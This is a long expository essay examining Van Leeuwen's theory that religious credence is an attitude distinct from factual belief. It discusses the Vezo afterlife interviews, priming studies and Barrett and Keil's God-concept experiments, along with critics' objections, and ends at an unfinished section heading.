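# Religious and ideological credence as attitudes distinct from factual belief

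## Two attitudes that both go by the name of belief

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen uses "religious credence" for an attitude he thinks many people take toward the doctrines and stories of their religion. He means a reverential attitude that forms part of a person's identity, although many philosophers use "credence" for a degree of probability. He contrasts it with factual belief, the matter-of-fact attitude in which people hold that dogs have noses or that the supermarket closes at nine. English speakers use the verb "believe" for both. Van Leeuwen thinks the shared word hides a difference in kind, much as "jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He set out the theory in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (*Cognition*, 2014) and expanded it in a 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*.

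The theory also applies outside religion. People can take the same attitude to a political claim, and the theory calls this an ideological credence. In *Religion as Make-Believe*, a short online essay named after the book, Van Leeuwen (2026) repeats the book's slogan on this point: "Anything can be sacralized."

### Attitude and content

Content is what a mind represents, such as that coffee is acidic. A cognitive attitude is the way a mind holds and uses a content that represents how things are or might be. Believing, imagining and hypothesising are cognitive attitudes, but desiring and hoping are not, since they represent how the agent would like things to be. Any attitude can in principle go with any content. For example, Bob believes that coffee is acidic, while Jennifer only hypothesises that it is, so they have different attitudes to the same content. Sam believes that coffee is alkaline,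 which is the same attitude as Bob's with a different content, and Greg hypothesises that it is alkaline.

People can also relate to the same religious idea in different ways. In *Response Overview*, a reply to critics of the book, Van Leeuwen (2025) describes five people with different attitudes toward the claim that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, saw the angel Moroni. Esther doubts it, Barry hopes it, John playfully imagines it, Sam factually believes it and Brigham "religiously credes" it. Cognitive scientists of religion have mostly studied the content of religious ideas, such as supernatural agents who are slightly counterintuitive and know socially important things. Van Leeuwen objects that studying content can't explain how Barry's hoping differs from John's imagining.

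Van Leeuwen also compares two beliefs that someone is alive. A woman who missed the news of Margaret Thatcher's death in April 2013 believes that Thatcher is alive, and a devout Christian believes that Jesus Christ is alive. Van Leeuwen hypothesizes that the two attitudes differ, but the example does not establish this, because the contents differ as well. Someone who holds the one-attitude view, that religious and ordinary beliefs are the same attitude and differ only in content, confidence or circumstances, can accept the example. Konrad Szocik takes this side in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, where he locates the difference in content. To make progress against this view, Van Leeuwen needs an account of what makes one attitude different from another.

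### What separates believing from imagining

He had come to that problem through work unrelated to religion. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in KNKX's *Are Factual And Religious Belief The Same?* that during his doctoral work at Stanford he had to face David Hume's question of how believing that something is real differs from entertaining it as a fiction.

Beliefs and imaginings can both move people to act, so motivating action cannot be what distinguishes them. Donald Davidson gave the standard account of how beliefs motivate action in 1963. Other things being equal, a belief causes actions that would satisfy the agent's desires if the belief were true. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is a coffee shop two blocks up walks two blocks. J. David Velleman argued in 2000 that other attitudes do this as well, and Van Leeuwen illustrates the point with a child called Benny, who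 wants to hug his mother while she is away. Benny imagines that his teddy bear is his mother and hugs it. The hug would satisfy his desire if the imagining were true, so imagining also fits Davidson's account, at least in some circumstances.

Van Leeuwen keeps Davidson's condition and adds three marks of factual belief: practical setting independence, cognitive governance and evidential vulnerability.

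The first difference concerns where an attitude guides behaviour. The psychologists Golomb and Kuersten (1996) had adults and children pretend to be on a picnic, using Playdough for cookies. Then an adult took a real bite of the Playdough. This surprised and even disconcerted the children, so they must have kept track all along of what the "cookie" really was. On Van Leeuwen's account, children rely on factual belief in two ways during the game. They need to know what Playdough is like to use it as a cookie, and they need to register the real bite to stop pretending.

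An attitude has practical setting independence if and only if it guides behaviour in every practical setting where its content bears on what the agent does. The condition about relevance answers the objection that every belief depends on context. Someone's factual beliefs about Napoleon do not usually affect how they order pizza, but if the shop offers a discount for Napoleon trivia, they can use those beliefs to answer. By contrast, a person who likes to imagine *being* Napoleon does not give their own name as the answer to a trivia question, even for the discount.

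The children's surprise is good evidence for half of this contrast, that factual belief remains active during pretence. For the other half, that imagining is inactive outside pretence, Van Leeuwen relies on the psychologist Paul Harris's observation that a make-believe stipulation lasts only as long as the game, and on examples like the pizza shop. This second claim is plausible enough for games, but whether it also holds for religion is an empirical question.

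Michael Bratman drew a related distinction in 1992. He held that a person's beliefs form the default background to their planning in every context, but that they can adjust this background for a particular purpose by taking something as given. He called this acceptance in a context. Someone can assume that it will rain tomorrow, just to be safe, without believing that it will. Van Leeuwen generalises the idea, using the term "secondary cognitive attitude" for any attitude that works only in its own setting against a background of factual belief. For example, a person who assumes for the sake of argument that coffee causes cancer talks like a believer until the argument is over, and a scientist may stop acting on a hypothesis on leaving the lab. Van Leeuwen goes on to argue that religious credence is also a secondary cognitive attitude.

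Cognitive governance concerns how an attitude affects the rest of a person's thinking. In Van Leeuwen's example, most people who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat into the sea go on to imagine it sinking, though the fall doesn't logically entail the sinking. They rely on two factual beliefs, that the *David* is marble and that marble sinks. But a person who knows that the statue is marble and imagines it going overboard does not come to believe that it is now sinking.

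Van Leeuwen defines governance as a relation between classes of attitudes. Class X governs class Y if and only if attitudes in X supply the background information that supports inferences from members of Y to new members of Y. Every class trivially governs itself. Factual belief is distinctive because it also governs the other classes, which do not govern it. He argues that this relation has to be one-way because, if imaginings informed factual beliefs as freely as factual beliefs inform imaginings, people would lose track of what is real each time they encountered a story.

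Experiments support part of this. Harris and Kavanaugh (1993) had a stuffed teddy "pour" milk and then asked children to dry the wet part of the floor. The children reliably sponged the patch beneath the pouring, which nobody had pointed out, so they must have drawn on what they knew about falling liquid. Weisberg and colleagues (2013) asked children to choose pictures that continued a story. The children chose realistic ones by a large margin, even when the story had been fantastical so far. Adults in a similar study matched the continuation to the genre, so factual belief is evidently not the only thing that fills gaps in fiction. Van Leeuwen allows for this by saying that readers of fantasy import what he calls genre truths on top of the more basic layer that factual belief provides. He knew of no experiments on hypotheses and offers an example instead. A chemist who hypothesises that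 a reaction produces acetylene, and who factually believes that acetylene is flammable, will form the sub-hypothesis that the reaction produces something flammable. If the chemist merely hypothesises that acetylene is flammable, no factual belief about the product follows.

Evidential vulnerability is about how an attitude comes to an end. A man factually believes that his bike is in the garage. He looks, there is no bike, and the belief is gone. He may also have believed that Bryan was not using the bike. That belief can go too, given what else he believes, although he never sees Bryan riding. Van Leeuwen's definition is recursive so as to cover both cases:

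- An attitude is evidentially vulnerable if it is involuntarily prone to disappear when it conflicts with perception, or when its holder realises that it leads to a contradiction.
- An attitude is also evidentially vulnerable if it is involuntarily prone to disappear when it contradicts, or fails to cohere with, other attitudes that are evidentially vulnerable.
- Nothing else is evidentially vulnerable.

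The clause about contradiction covers mathematical beliefs, which no one can check by looking. The word "involuntarily" is needed because people also revise some secondary attitudes in light of evidence, but by choice. For example, someone can keep a hypothesis for a while after a result that counts against it.

The last clause makes the evidentially vulnerable attitudes the smallest class that the two earlier clauses generate, so every member must connect, through some chain, to perception or to a recognised contradiction. Someone might hold a system of doctrines and be disposed to give up any one of them if they gave up the others, but let nothing outside the system count against it. This definition excludes those doctrines even though they are sensitive to each other.

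Children seem to manage the longer chains early. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2012), three- and five-year-olds heard one character name familiar objects, such as a pencil, correctly and another name them incorrectly. When one of the characters later named unfamiliar objects, the children based their inferences on the names if that character had been accurate before, and otherwise on how the objects looked. To do this, a child has to reject a label that conflicts with what they see, then use the speaker's record to decide whether to rely on later labels.

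Van Leeuwen's account requires evidence to have some influence on factual belief, but other things can influence it too, so people need not be fully rational. This is a weaker requirement than that of some philosophers, including Davidson, who have held that belief makes no sense outside a rational system. Others have answered them with long lists of human irrationalities.

In the 2014 paper, involuntariness appeared only as a word in this definition, but in the 2023 book it became a fourth mark. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a person who opens the fridge, sees beer and cannot help believing that there is beer in it. Religious credence, by contrast, is supposed to be voluntary. Schwitzgebel glosses this as "in some sense" chosen. The qualification is needed because, although converts may well choose their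 religion, a person who grew up in one may never have faced the choice.

### Why the marks should occur together, and where they come apart

Three separate properties do not automatically make a kind, but Van Leeuwen expects these to cluster because of what factual beliefs are for. Suppose there is a ditch ahead. A person who thought the path was clear can learn otherwise, because factual beliefs respond to evidence. The ditch is still there during a game of make-believe, so it would be dangerous for the belief about it to switch off when the setting changes. Because factual beliefs respond to evidence, they are also a good stock of information about what exists and how it behaves. Speculation needs that information if it is to be about real ditches and real dogs at all, which is why factual beliefs govern it.

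This argument is about good design, and actual minds need not be designed that way. Van Leeuwen himself gives intuitive beliefs as an exception. These are the expectations about physics, living things and other minds that people hold without instruction. They guide behaviour in every setting and govern what people imagine, but, as the psychologist Michael McCloskey stressed in 1983, intuitive expectations about physical events are hard to change through education or evidence. Intuitive beliefs have two of the marks of factual belief but lack evidential vulnerability. Van Leeuwen's explanation is that natural selection shaped them as evidence shapes factual beliefs, in both cases through exposure to the physical world.

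He calls factual belief and religious credence attractor positions, meaning points in a space of possible attitudes around which actual attitudes tend to cluster, though some fall in between. For theoretical purposes, he names one mixed case, extremist credence, which would ignore evidence, as religious credence does, but guide action in every setting and govern thought widely. He doubts that anyone fully has this attitude, but he considers approaching it a vice, because he thinks an attitude's influence over thought and action should be in balance with its openness to evidence. On his view, an attitude that stays within its appropriate setting and does not govern other attitudes is immune to criticism for lacking evidence.

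Schwitzgebel grants that the theory allows for attitudes that fall between the two clusters, but suspects that these are the normal case. Examples include a father's conviction that his teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion, or a philosopher's that a certain theory of belief is the best one. People half choose such views, overlook some counterevidence, and express them more readily in some company than in others. If religious attitudes are often like this, they form a "smear of intermediate cases" rather than two clusters. The disagreement is about how attitudes are distributed across a population, so examples of either kind cannot settle it.

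### The marks of religious credence

Hypotheses and daydreams also lack the marks of factual belief, so Van Leeuwen gives credence three marks of its own to distinguish it from them.

An attitude has perceived normative orientation if and only if the agent regards the actions it guides as virtuous because it guides them. The actions need not be good by anyone else's standards. Merely following a convention does not qualify, since following the rules of chess does not feel like turning toward a higher good. Credences can guide action in this way by giving people someone to imitate, as in the medieval Christian practice of reliving Christ's life and suffering, or by structuring a ritual. Worshippers with a credence that the ancestors want choice meat will ceremonially slaughter an animal for them, and then typically eat the meat themselves. Van Leeuwen also cites experiments in which reminders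 of religious ideas made people cheat less and cooperate more. These results fit his claim but don't really test it, because they measure what people did, and the definition concerns how people regard what they do.

A class of attitudes has the property of free elaboration if and only if the agent builds imaginatively on some members to produce new ones, in ways that no deduction, induction or other rational inference could support. Van Leeuwen's main example is "Sinners in the Hands of an Angry God", a sermon that Jonathan Edwards preached in colonial New England in 1741. Edwards told his listeners that God was angrier with many people then alive, doubtless including many in the congregation, than with many already in hell. The Bible describes an angry God, but on Van Leeuwen's reading nothing in it entails this ranking. Edwards, or someone he borrowed from, made it up, and meant it with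 complete seriousness. People do not elaborate on their factual beliefs in this way. A person who believes that there are raw almonds in the cupboard does not go on to believe that there are cashews too, even though the two beliefs are compatible.

Van Leeuwen sees invention in Edwards's sermon. If Edwards was instead reasoning from scripture, even badly, the sermon gives the definition less support. Blends of two religions are better evidence, because someone who combines Christianity with ancestor worship arrives at ideas that neither tradition implies.

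Vulnerability to special authority concerns who can create or remove a credence. A special authority is a revered figure whom the community has given an anointed role, such as a priest, shaman or guru. A credence is vulnerable to such a figure if and only if its holder is prone to lose it on seeing that it contradicts the figure's pronouncements, and to lose it because they came from that figure. People also tend to form new credences on the authority's word. Van Leeuwen contrasts this with the authority of somebody who knows a subject, such as plants or the streets of Cleveland. A church can fire its pastor for an extramarital affair, for example, whereas a company is unlikely to fire an expert computer consultant for one.

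The philosopher Neil Levy sees no need for a second kind of authority. He thinks a churchgoer who accepts from her pastor that a snake talked in Eden is like a student who accepts *E = mc²* from her astronomy professor, since each relies on testimony from someone who seems competent and benevolent. In *Group identity and the willful subversion of rationality*, Van Leeuwen replies that Levy overlooks what the churchgoer gains by accepting the doctrine. A group has reason to distrust a member whose loyalty would shift with the evidence, so holding a doctrine regardless of the evidence helps a person belong. Van Leeuwen calls this p-irrationality, with "p" for "purposeful". He also thinks a doctrine's lack of truth often helps it mark out a group, because any rational outsider is likely to share a fully rational belief.

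That is a reason such an attitude might be useful, but it doesn't show that churchgoers have it. The fired pastor doesn't settle the question either, because his congregation may see an adulterer as less benevolent and so, on Levy's account, as a worse witness. A better test would be a leader who kept the congregation's reverence but turned out to know nothing about the subject. Levy should expect the congregation's belief to weaken, while Van Leeuwen should expect their credence to remain unchanged.

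### Two maps in use at once

Philosophers often describe beliefs as the map by which we steer, and Van Leeuwen thinks people steer by several. On his account, a religious person has a factual map, which comes from perception and reasoning and helps her avoid physical hazards. She also has a second map, laid over the first, that marks places, people and events as holy, sinful or eternal. Authorities supply much of this second map, and she works out the rest herself. It takes some care to notice that there are two maps, because the second marks things that are also on the first.

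People use both maps at the same moment. A devout Catholic who takes the sacrament is aware of the texture of the wafer, just as the child at the picnic is aware of the Playdough. The factual map also helps to maintain the other one, since a believer needs factual beliefs about what the priest said in order to take up what the priest teaches. One critic of the book objected that two maps are too few, because people think differently in a bank, in a laboratory and at a concert. In *Response Overview* Van Leeuwen replies that those are different subjects, whereas his maps are different attitudes, and that "two" is the number of layers guiding a single action, not the number of attitudes people have.

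Both credences and factual beliefs can be true or false, because truth depends on how a content relates to the world and not on how somebody holds it. The theory also allows religion and science to contradict each other, which Stephen Jay Gould hoped to prevent by giving them separate domains. Van Leeuwen thinks that most religions do make claims about the world, and a person's credence can flatly contradict what she factually believes. The content of an idea never determines by itself which attitude a person takes toward it. A history student who misreads a textbook and a committed Maoist can agree that Mao's policies caused no famine, but the student factually believes it while the Maoist holds it as a credence. Similarly, some religious people factually believe their doctrines. Van Leeuwen suspects that many people, and probably most, have the two-map structure for their religious ideas,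 but he says that only research on each community can establish it. Schwitzgebel points out that the book contains no systematic evidence on the proportions, while its title suggests that make-believe is the typical case.

People have died rather than renounce a doctrine, which looks like proof that they believed it. Van Leeuwen, using an argument from Daniel Dennett, replies that a "belief" people will die to profess must be out of the ordinary, because he would at once deny that leaves grow on plants if the alternative were death. That seems right about professing, but it does not show what the attitude is, because a person who factually believed that God punishes apostates would also refuse to recant.

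Asking people directly is not much help in finding out whether a credence is always active. Credences signal membership of a group, so a question about someone's faith tests their loyalty and thereby activates the credence. Van Leeuwen compares this to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on. He proposes studying people when they do not feel that their commitment is in question, and he thinks some existing experiments do this, including one among the Vezo of Madagascar, whose answers about the dead varied with the setting of the story they heard. The precaution is sensible, but it lets a defender of the theory discount much of what believers say when they insist that their faith is with them all the time, so the evidence has to come mainly from what they do and say when nobody has asked about it.

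## Ancestors among the Vezo: convictions that depend on the setting

Van Leeuwen opens his 2014 paper with a study of how the Vezo, who live by fishing on the western coast of Madagascar, think about the dead. He believes it shows a religious attitude that is active in some settings and not in others. The Vezo take their dead relatives into account in much of what they do. They keep taboos that the ancestors laid down and expect to fall ill if they break one. They inform the ancestors before making a journey or building a house, so that the ancestors won't question them about it. A dead woman may appear in a dream to complain that nobody has cleaned her "house", meaning her tomb. But the Vezo also have direct experience of death. Children prod the gills and eyes of the day's catch, and an elder's corpse may stay in the village for three or four days before burial.

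### Two stories about a dead man

The anthropologist Rita Astuti did long periods of fieldwork in Betania, a Vezo village of about a thousand people. Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, report her interviews there with 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults aged 19 to 71. Half of each group heard about Rampy, who caught malaria, had four injections in hospital and died three days after arriving. The other half heard about Rapeto, who died with many of his grandchildren around him. They now often dream of him, and his family are happy to have finished the work on his tomb.

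Astuti then asked fourteen questions about the dead man. Seven were about his body, such as whether his heart beats and whether a cut on his hand heals, and seven were about his mind, such as whether he feels hungry, knows his wife's name or misses his children. She introduced them with "Now that Rampy is dead" or "Now that Rapeto is over there at the tombs". The second phrase doesn't presuppose an afterlife, since Rapeto's body is in the tomb.

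| | Hospital story | Tomb story |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of "does not work" answers, out of 14 | 12.12 | 9.92 |
| Children who said that everything had stopped | 46% | 4% |
| Adults who said that everything had stopped | 35% | 17% |

So the choice of story changed about two answers in fourteen. People also gave more "does not work" answers for the body than for the mind, averaging 6.22 and 4.80 out of seven. Adults were more likely than children to say that the mind still works, especially on questions about knowing, remembering and missing people.

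The percentages come from small groups of about 28 children and 23 adults per story, so the table compares roughly thirteen children with one, and eight adults with four. The contrast is striking among the children but much weaker among the adults, who are responsible for keeping the ancestors happy. People who treated body and mind differently nearly always said that the mind continued to work. About two thirds of the adults who heard the hospital story still said that something went on working after death, which suggests that many adults kept the idea that the dead live on even after a story about malaria and injections.

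Harris had already found a similar effect in Spain. As Astuti and Harris summarise it, Harris and Giménez (2005) told 7- and 11-year-olds at secular schools in Madrid about the death of a grandparent. In one version a doctor talks to a child about it, and in the other a priest does. Children who heard the doctor's version said most functions stop at death, while those who heard the priest's version said some continue, particularly mental ones. The 11-year-olds showed this double view more clearly than the 7-year-olds.

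In a second study in Betania, Astuti asked younger children about a dead man and a dead bird. The five-year-olds answered at chance. The seven-year-olds said that nearly everything stops at death, for man and bird alike, and made no exception for the mind, though none of them had heard a story about a tomb. Astuti and Harris conclude that belief in an afterlife tends to develop once children already understand death as the end of life. This order fits Van Leeuwen's view of credence as a second layer over factual belief, but it doesn't show that credence is a separate attitude. Harris and Koenig (2006), in *Trust in Testimony*, point out that children rely on other people's word about the shape of the earth as well as about God's special powers. A child who first thinks the ground is flat and later learns that the earth is a sphere has acquired a new belief without acquiring a new kind of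 attitude.

### From two answers to two attitudes

Van Leeuwen argues that the one-attitude view can only explain these results by building the setting into the content of people's beliefs. A Vezo man would have to believe that if he is in a religious ritual, the ancestor can see, and that if he is in a naturalistic setting, the ancestor is a lifeless corpse. Together, these beliefs imply that the ancestor's life comes and goes as the man enters and leaves the ritual. Van Leeuwen sees no independent evidence that people have beliefs with this structure. He thinks it is simpler to say that the man has a factual belief that the ancestor is a lifeless corpse and a religious credence that the ancestor can see, which stops guiding him when he leaves the ritual setting.

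This argument works only if the conditional beliefs are the best explanation the one-attitude view can offer, but that view has a more natural option. The Vezo have separate words for the body (*vata*), for something like the mind (*say*) and for something like the spirit (*fanahy*), and most adults say that the *fanahy* leaves the body for good at death. A man could therefore believe, in the ordinary way, that the body is finished and that the spirit lives on. These beliefs are compatible, and neither includes a condition about the setting. When Astuti asks whether "he" can see, it is natural to take "he" as the corpse after a story about a hospital death and as the ancestor after a story about a tomb.

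Astuti's last questions give a partial check on this explanation, because they name the body, the mind and the spirit separately. People still answered differently depending on the story, with an average of 2.33 "does not work" answers out of three after the hospital story and 1.98 after the tomb story. This difference is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, so the ambiguity of "he" may account for a good part of the larger effect.

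Another limitation is that nobody heard both stories, so the study compares groups and can't show any one person changing their answer. If the two groups were alike, some people must have been disposed to answer differently depending on the story, but the data can't identify them. People also differ whatever the setting. Astuti's *Ancestors and the Afterlife* reports that not all Vezo believe the spirit survives, and that different people interpret its survival in very different ways.

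Astuti's observations of funerals come closer than the interviews to showing the same people in both frames of mind. Those who wash a corpse use cold water because "it can't feel anything", and they yank at the tangled hair. Later, just before they nail the coffin shut, adults make the dead person's children look at their parent and order them never to call the parent's name again, as if the dead could hear and come back. This evidence is about behaviour, which Van Leeuwen's definition requires, whereas the interviews only recorded answers. But someone who thinks that the spirit has left the body can pull a corpse's hair and fear the spirit without inconsistency. Astuti and Harris write of two conceptions of death, each active in its own circumstances, which leaves open whether people take different attitudes to them.

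One could object that the belief about the corpse switches off as well, so that neither attitude forms the background to the other. Van Leeuwen replies that people performing a ritual still carry the corpse about, and so treat it as an object that cannot move itself. They may set its lifelessness aside for some purposes while still relying on it for others. The interviews support him. The average for the bodily questions was 6.22 out of seven across both stories, so even if everyone who heard about the hospital gave the full seven, the people who heard about the tomb must have averaged at least about 5.4. So they too mostly said that the dead man's body had stopped working.

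A more serious difficulty is that people seem to believe in an afterlife even when nothing prompts them to. Van Leeuwen reports a study by Bek and Lock (2011) in which people expressed less afterlife belief after a prompt about biology, but as much after an emotional prompt as with no prompt. This suggests that belief in an afterlife is the default and that thinking about biology suppresses it, whereas an attitude that works only in its own setting should need something to activate it. Van Leeuwen answers that the emotional prompt was not religious, so the study did not really test the effect of a religious setting. He adds that the effect of the biological prompt shows some dependence on setting. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why people with no prompt expressed so much afterlife belief. He also cites Huang, Cheng and Zhu (2013), who concluded that their two studies "fine-tune"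 the claim that afterlife beliefs depend on context, and he accepts that the claim needs adjusting.

Astuti and Harris proposed a way to test whether people have a default conception of death. If people had to answer quickly in a demanding task, they might use one conception regardless of the story. Astuti and Harris were inclined to predict that, if there was a difference, death as annihilation would come to mind more easily. That result would support Van Leeuwen's view that factual belief stays in the background across settings, although a belief can also come to mind faster because it is more familiar than another of the same kind.

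### Reminders in the environment

Levy accepts that some beliefs guide people in one place and not in another, but he attributes this to the surroundings. *In Praise of Outsourcing* (Levy, 2018) suggests that certain beliefs, both religious and secular, are coupled to cues. A cue may trigger an existing representation, or it may even be part of the belief. In an everyday case of triggering, a woman who believes she is out of milk walks past three shops without acting on the belief, then remembers it when she sees a carton. Nobody would conclude that her belief was a special kind of attitude. On this account, a tomb, a bad dream or an unexplained illness triggers beliefs about the ancestors in the same way. Levy had already argued in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that secular beliefs shift with context too.

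The same idea applies to an example that Van Leeuwen takes from Dennett. People who "believe" that God is always watching do things they would not do if their mothers were watching. An invisible God is easier to forget than a mother in the room. They might also be less sure that God is there.

Both accounts predict more talk of living ancestors after a story about a tomb, so the interviews are not evidence for one over the other. The accounts differ over what happens once a person already has the ancestors in mind. If Levy is right, the cue only brings the belief to mind, and the belief should then guide action like any other. If Van Leeuwen is right, a Vezo man who doesn't take himself to be in a religious setting should be able to think of an ancestor's demands without acting on them, just as people can daydream about being Napoleon without acting on it.

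A good test would be whether a man eats a taboo food when he is alone, far from the village, and something incidental has just reminded him of the ancestor who forbade it. Levy should expect him to avoid the food much as he would avoid a fish he thinks will make him ill. Van Leeuwen should expect him to be more willing to eat it than the fish, despite the reminder. A man who only half believed in the taboo might also eat the food, so the comparison should be with an ordinary danger he is equally unsure about.

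Before such a test, Van Leeuwen would have to say whether a taboo food creates a religious setting by itself. He defines that setting broadly, to include death, birth, unexplained illness, coincidences that seem to change a life, challenges to identity, and the places and practices that evoke any of these. According to Astuti and Harris, the Vezo consider the ancestors when they decide what food to avoid, where to build, whom to marry and when to leave or come back. If all these decisions count as part of the religious setting, it covers most of Vezo life, and the claim that the credence depends on its setting becomes much weaker. If they don't count, the belief guides behaviour well beyond its setting. This dilemma is probably a bigger problem for the Vezo example than anything in the interviews.

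Levy has since narrowed his own cue-based explanation in *Belief and the Failure to Act or Infer*, a reply to Joseph Sommer, who also defends the one-attitude view. Sommer points out that when the evidence for a belief is far away, reminders to act on it may be too. He uses this to explain the "Sunday effect", in which people follow the demands of their religion mainly when something makes it salient. Levy agrees that missing cues explain some failures to act. But he doubts that they fully explain failures to act on a belief that is central to someone's identity and often on their mind. A Vezo adult's belief in the ancestors seems to be such a belief.

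Levy explains many of the remaining cases by the content of the beliefs, as he also does in *There Is More to Belief than Van Leeuwen Believes* (2024). People often hold a belief in too little detail to work out what follows from it. This fits the Vezo quite well. Vezo adults are far from clear about what the mind and the spirit are, or where they are, so they may have no settled view on whether a dead man gets hungry, and a story could easily sway their answer.

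### The refrigerator light

Any test of these accounts has to deal with Van Leeuwen's refrigerator-light problem, which is that asking about someone's faith can itself activate the credence. He thinks the Vezo and Spanish studies avoid it, and for the Vezo study he has a good case. Astuti asked people about the stomach and the wife of a fictional man, rather than whether they believed in the ancestors. She first explained that the questions had more than one possible answer and that she was interested in different opinions. In *What Happens After Death?*, Astuti (2007) explains that she did not want to elicit beliefs people had already put into words, because earlier research in Madagascar had shown her how misleading these could be. What Vezo adults said about how children come to resemble their parents differed significantly from the knowledge they used when she asked them to predict new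 cases.

But even a question that has nothing to do with loyalty can suggest an answer. Someone who has just heard about a well-built tomb may reasonably assume the conversation is about ancestors and answer accordingly. The hint is stronger in the Spanish study, where a child may just say what the priest or the doctor would say. In both studies, people's answers could vary with the setting even if their attitudes stayed the same.

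The refrigerator problem also affects Bek and Lock's result. Van Leeuwen could say that people with no prompt expressed so much afterlife belief because the questions activated the credence. He would then have to explain why the questions did not do the same for people who had just been thinking about biology. Perhaps the biological prompt was strong enough to counteract the questions. But if he can appeal to the questions when belief is high and to the prompt when it is low, the results no longer test his theory. Watching what people do in private is a better solution, which is why the man with the taboo food needs to be alone.

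### What the priming studies add

Van Leeuwen cites one more study in which he thinks people's loyalty is not in question. Gervais and Norenzayan (2012) reported that analytic tasks, such as math problems, made both religious and non-religious people less inclined to report belief in supernatural beings. Even looking at a picture of Rodin's *Thinker* had this effect. Van Leeuwen calls this "analytic deactivation" and suggests that analytic thought takes people out of the religious setting and back to their factual beliefs. He argues that content can't be the whole explanation, because people can solve a math word problem about ghosts.

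An argument should not rely on effects this delicate until large independent studies have replicated them. Even if the effect is real, it gives little reason to posit a second attitude, because thinking hard could make people less confident in an ordinary belief and so less likely to report it. Van Leeuwen also cites research by Pennycook and others in which people who think more analytically tended to be less religious. Those correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether any one person's attitude switches on and off.

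The same caution applies to the experiments in which religious reminders made people cheat less and cooperate more. Van Leeuwen notes that the extra help may go mainly to members of the person's own group. If these effects are real, they show that religious reminders can change behaviour, but Levy would also expect this of an ordinary belief coupled to cues.

Without the priming studies, Van Leeuwen still has the interviews in Betania and Madrid and Astuti's observations of funerals, but he loses most of his evidence about what takes people out of the religious setting. Bek and Lock's biological prompt is the nearest substitute, but it is directly related to the questions, so it may lower afterlife belief just by making people think about dead bodies.

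## Doctrines about God that do not guide inference

The Vezo interviews concerned where a religious attitude is active. Van Leeuwen also claims that such an attitude lacks cognitive governance over the rest of a person's thinking. His main evidence is an experiment in Barrett and Keil's *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), which compared what university students professed about God with how they filled gaps in stories about God.

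### The boy in the river

Barrett and Keil recorded eight stories of about a hundred words each. In one, a boy swimming alone in a river gets his leg stuck between two rocks and prays. God is answering a prayer in another part of the world at the time, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. The story leaves open whether God finished with the other prayer first or dealt with both at once.

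After each story, the students heard eight or nine statements and had about two seconds to mark whether the story had included each one. Across the eight stories, 44 statements were about plain events, such as the boy swimming alone. Another 22 gave God a human limitation that the story had not mentioned, so the right answer was always "no". One example was that God had only just finished answering the other prayer. The limitations included being in one particular place, attending to one thing at a time and being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet.

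The students also filled in a questionnaire on whether God knows everything, can do several mental tasks at once or needs to be near something to see it. Barrett and Keil did not want to rely on direct questions alone, because people tend to answer them with the theology they know. They may hesitate to admit the more human picture of God they use in daily life, since it could seem childish.

Westh (2011) reviews the results critically in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*. The 22 students in the first version were right about 86.2% of the plain statements but only 38.8% of the statements about God, where guessing would have given 50%. So they attributed about three in five of the human limitations to God, though on the questionnaire they agreed almost unanimously that God has no such limits. Poor memory doesn't fully explain the errors, because students often humanised God even with transcripts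 of the stories in front of them. Barrett later found a similar pattern among Hindus. In a review of such research, Heiphetz and Lane (2016) report that adults distinguish God's mind from human minds explicitly, but much less in their implicit responses. Children's ideas often resemble these implicit responses.

The wording of the stories may exaggerate the effect. Someone who hears that God was busy elsewhere but responded "before long" could infer that the boy had to wait. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because when Barrett and Keil made 15 other students' theological beliefs more salient before giving them the same task, it changed how far the students humanised God.

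Westh points out that the score counts being in one place, which is a limitation of rocks as well as people, but leaves out some mental activities that the stories attribute to God, such as listening and enjoying. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of how far people give God a human mind. This matters less for Van Leeuwen's argument, which requires only that people ignore a doctrine they profess.

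The choice of participants is a bigger problem for him. Many were atheists or agnostics, who answered the questionnaire on the assumption that God exists, but he describes the participants as members of religions that teach that God is all-powerful and present everywhere. An atheist has no religious credence about God, so an average that includes atheists is poor evidence of how credences work.

### From recall errors to a missing power of governance

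Van Leeuwen argues from the students' errors in these steps:

1. The students imagine the events of the story, which does not settle whether God helps two people at once.
2. They need background information to fill this gap.
3. They profess a doctrine on which God could help both people at once.
4. They fill the gap with an intuitive expectation instead, namely that an agent attends to one thing at a time.
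5. So the doctrine does not govern what they imagine, as a factual belief would.

An all-powerful God could still choose to help people one after another, so the students can't infer what happened in the river from the doctrine in step 3. The doctrine should only stop them from being sure that the other prayer came first.

Step 5 is more doubtful, because intuitive expectations can also override factual beliefs. Van Leeuwen himself cites research in which physics teachers made mistakes about the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. The teachers still believed their physics, but it is hard to apply quickly. The students may have failed to use the doctrine for the same reason. Barrett proposed a similar explanation in 1999, that people have both simple and complex concepts of the same thing and use the simple ones when they have to draw inferences quickly. Westh notes that many researchers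 now treat this explanation as an established fact. However, students also made errors when they had a transcript to hand, which suggests that strain on memory is not the only cause.

The effect of reminders also counts against Van Leeuwen's reading. Seven students in the first version answered the questionnaire before hearing the stories, and this seemed to reduce their errors about God. If thinking about a doctrine changes how someone fills in the details of a story, the doctrine governs what they imagine, at least for a while. Van Leeuwen could reply that the questionnaire put the students in a religious setting. But he defines such settings so broadly that a story in which God answers a desperate prayer should already have put them in one.

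Laura Maguire, commenting on Van Leeuwen's Philosophy Talk blog post *Theological Correctness Part II* (2014), suggested that believers may just hold contradictory beliefs and use whichever suits the context. Van Leeuwen replied that people drop one of two contradictory factual beliefs as soon as they notice the contradiction, whereas they notice the conflict between their two ideas of God and keep both. But he overlooks his own exception for intuitive beliefs, which resist correction and include the expectation that agents do one thing at a time. A physics teacher can find an intuition about a ball's motion compelling while knowing it is wrong, and the teacher's belief in the physics is still a factual belief.

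### Pork among the Itza'

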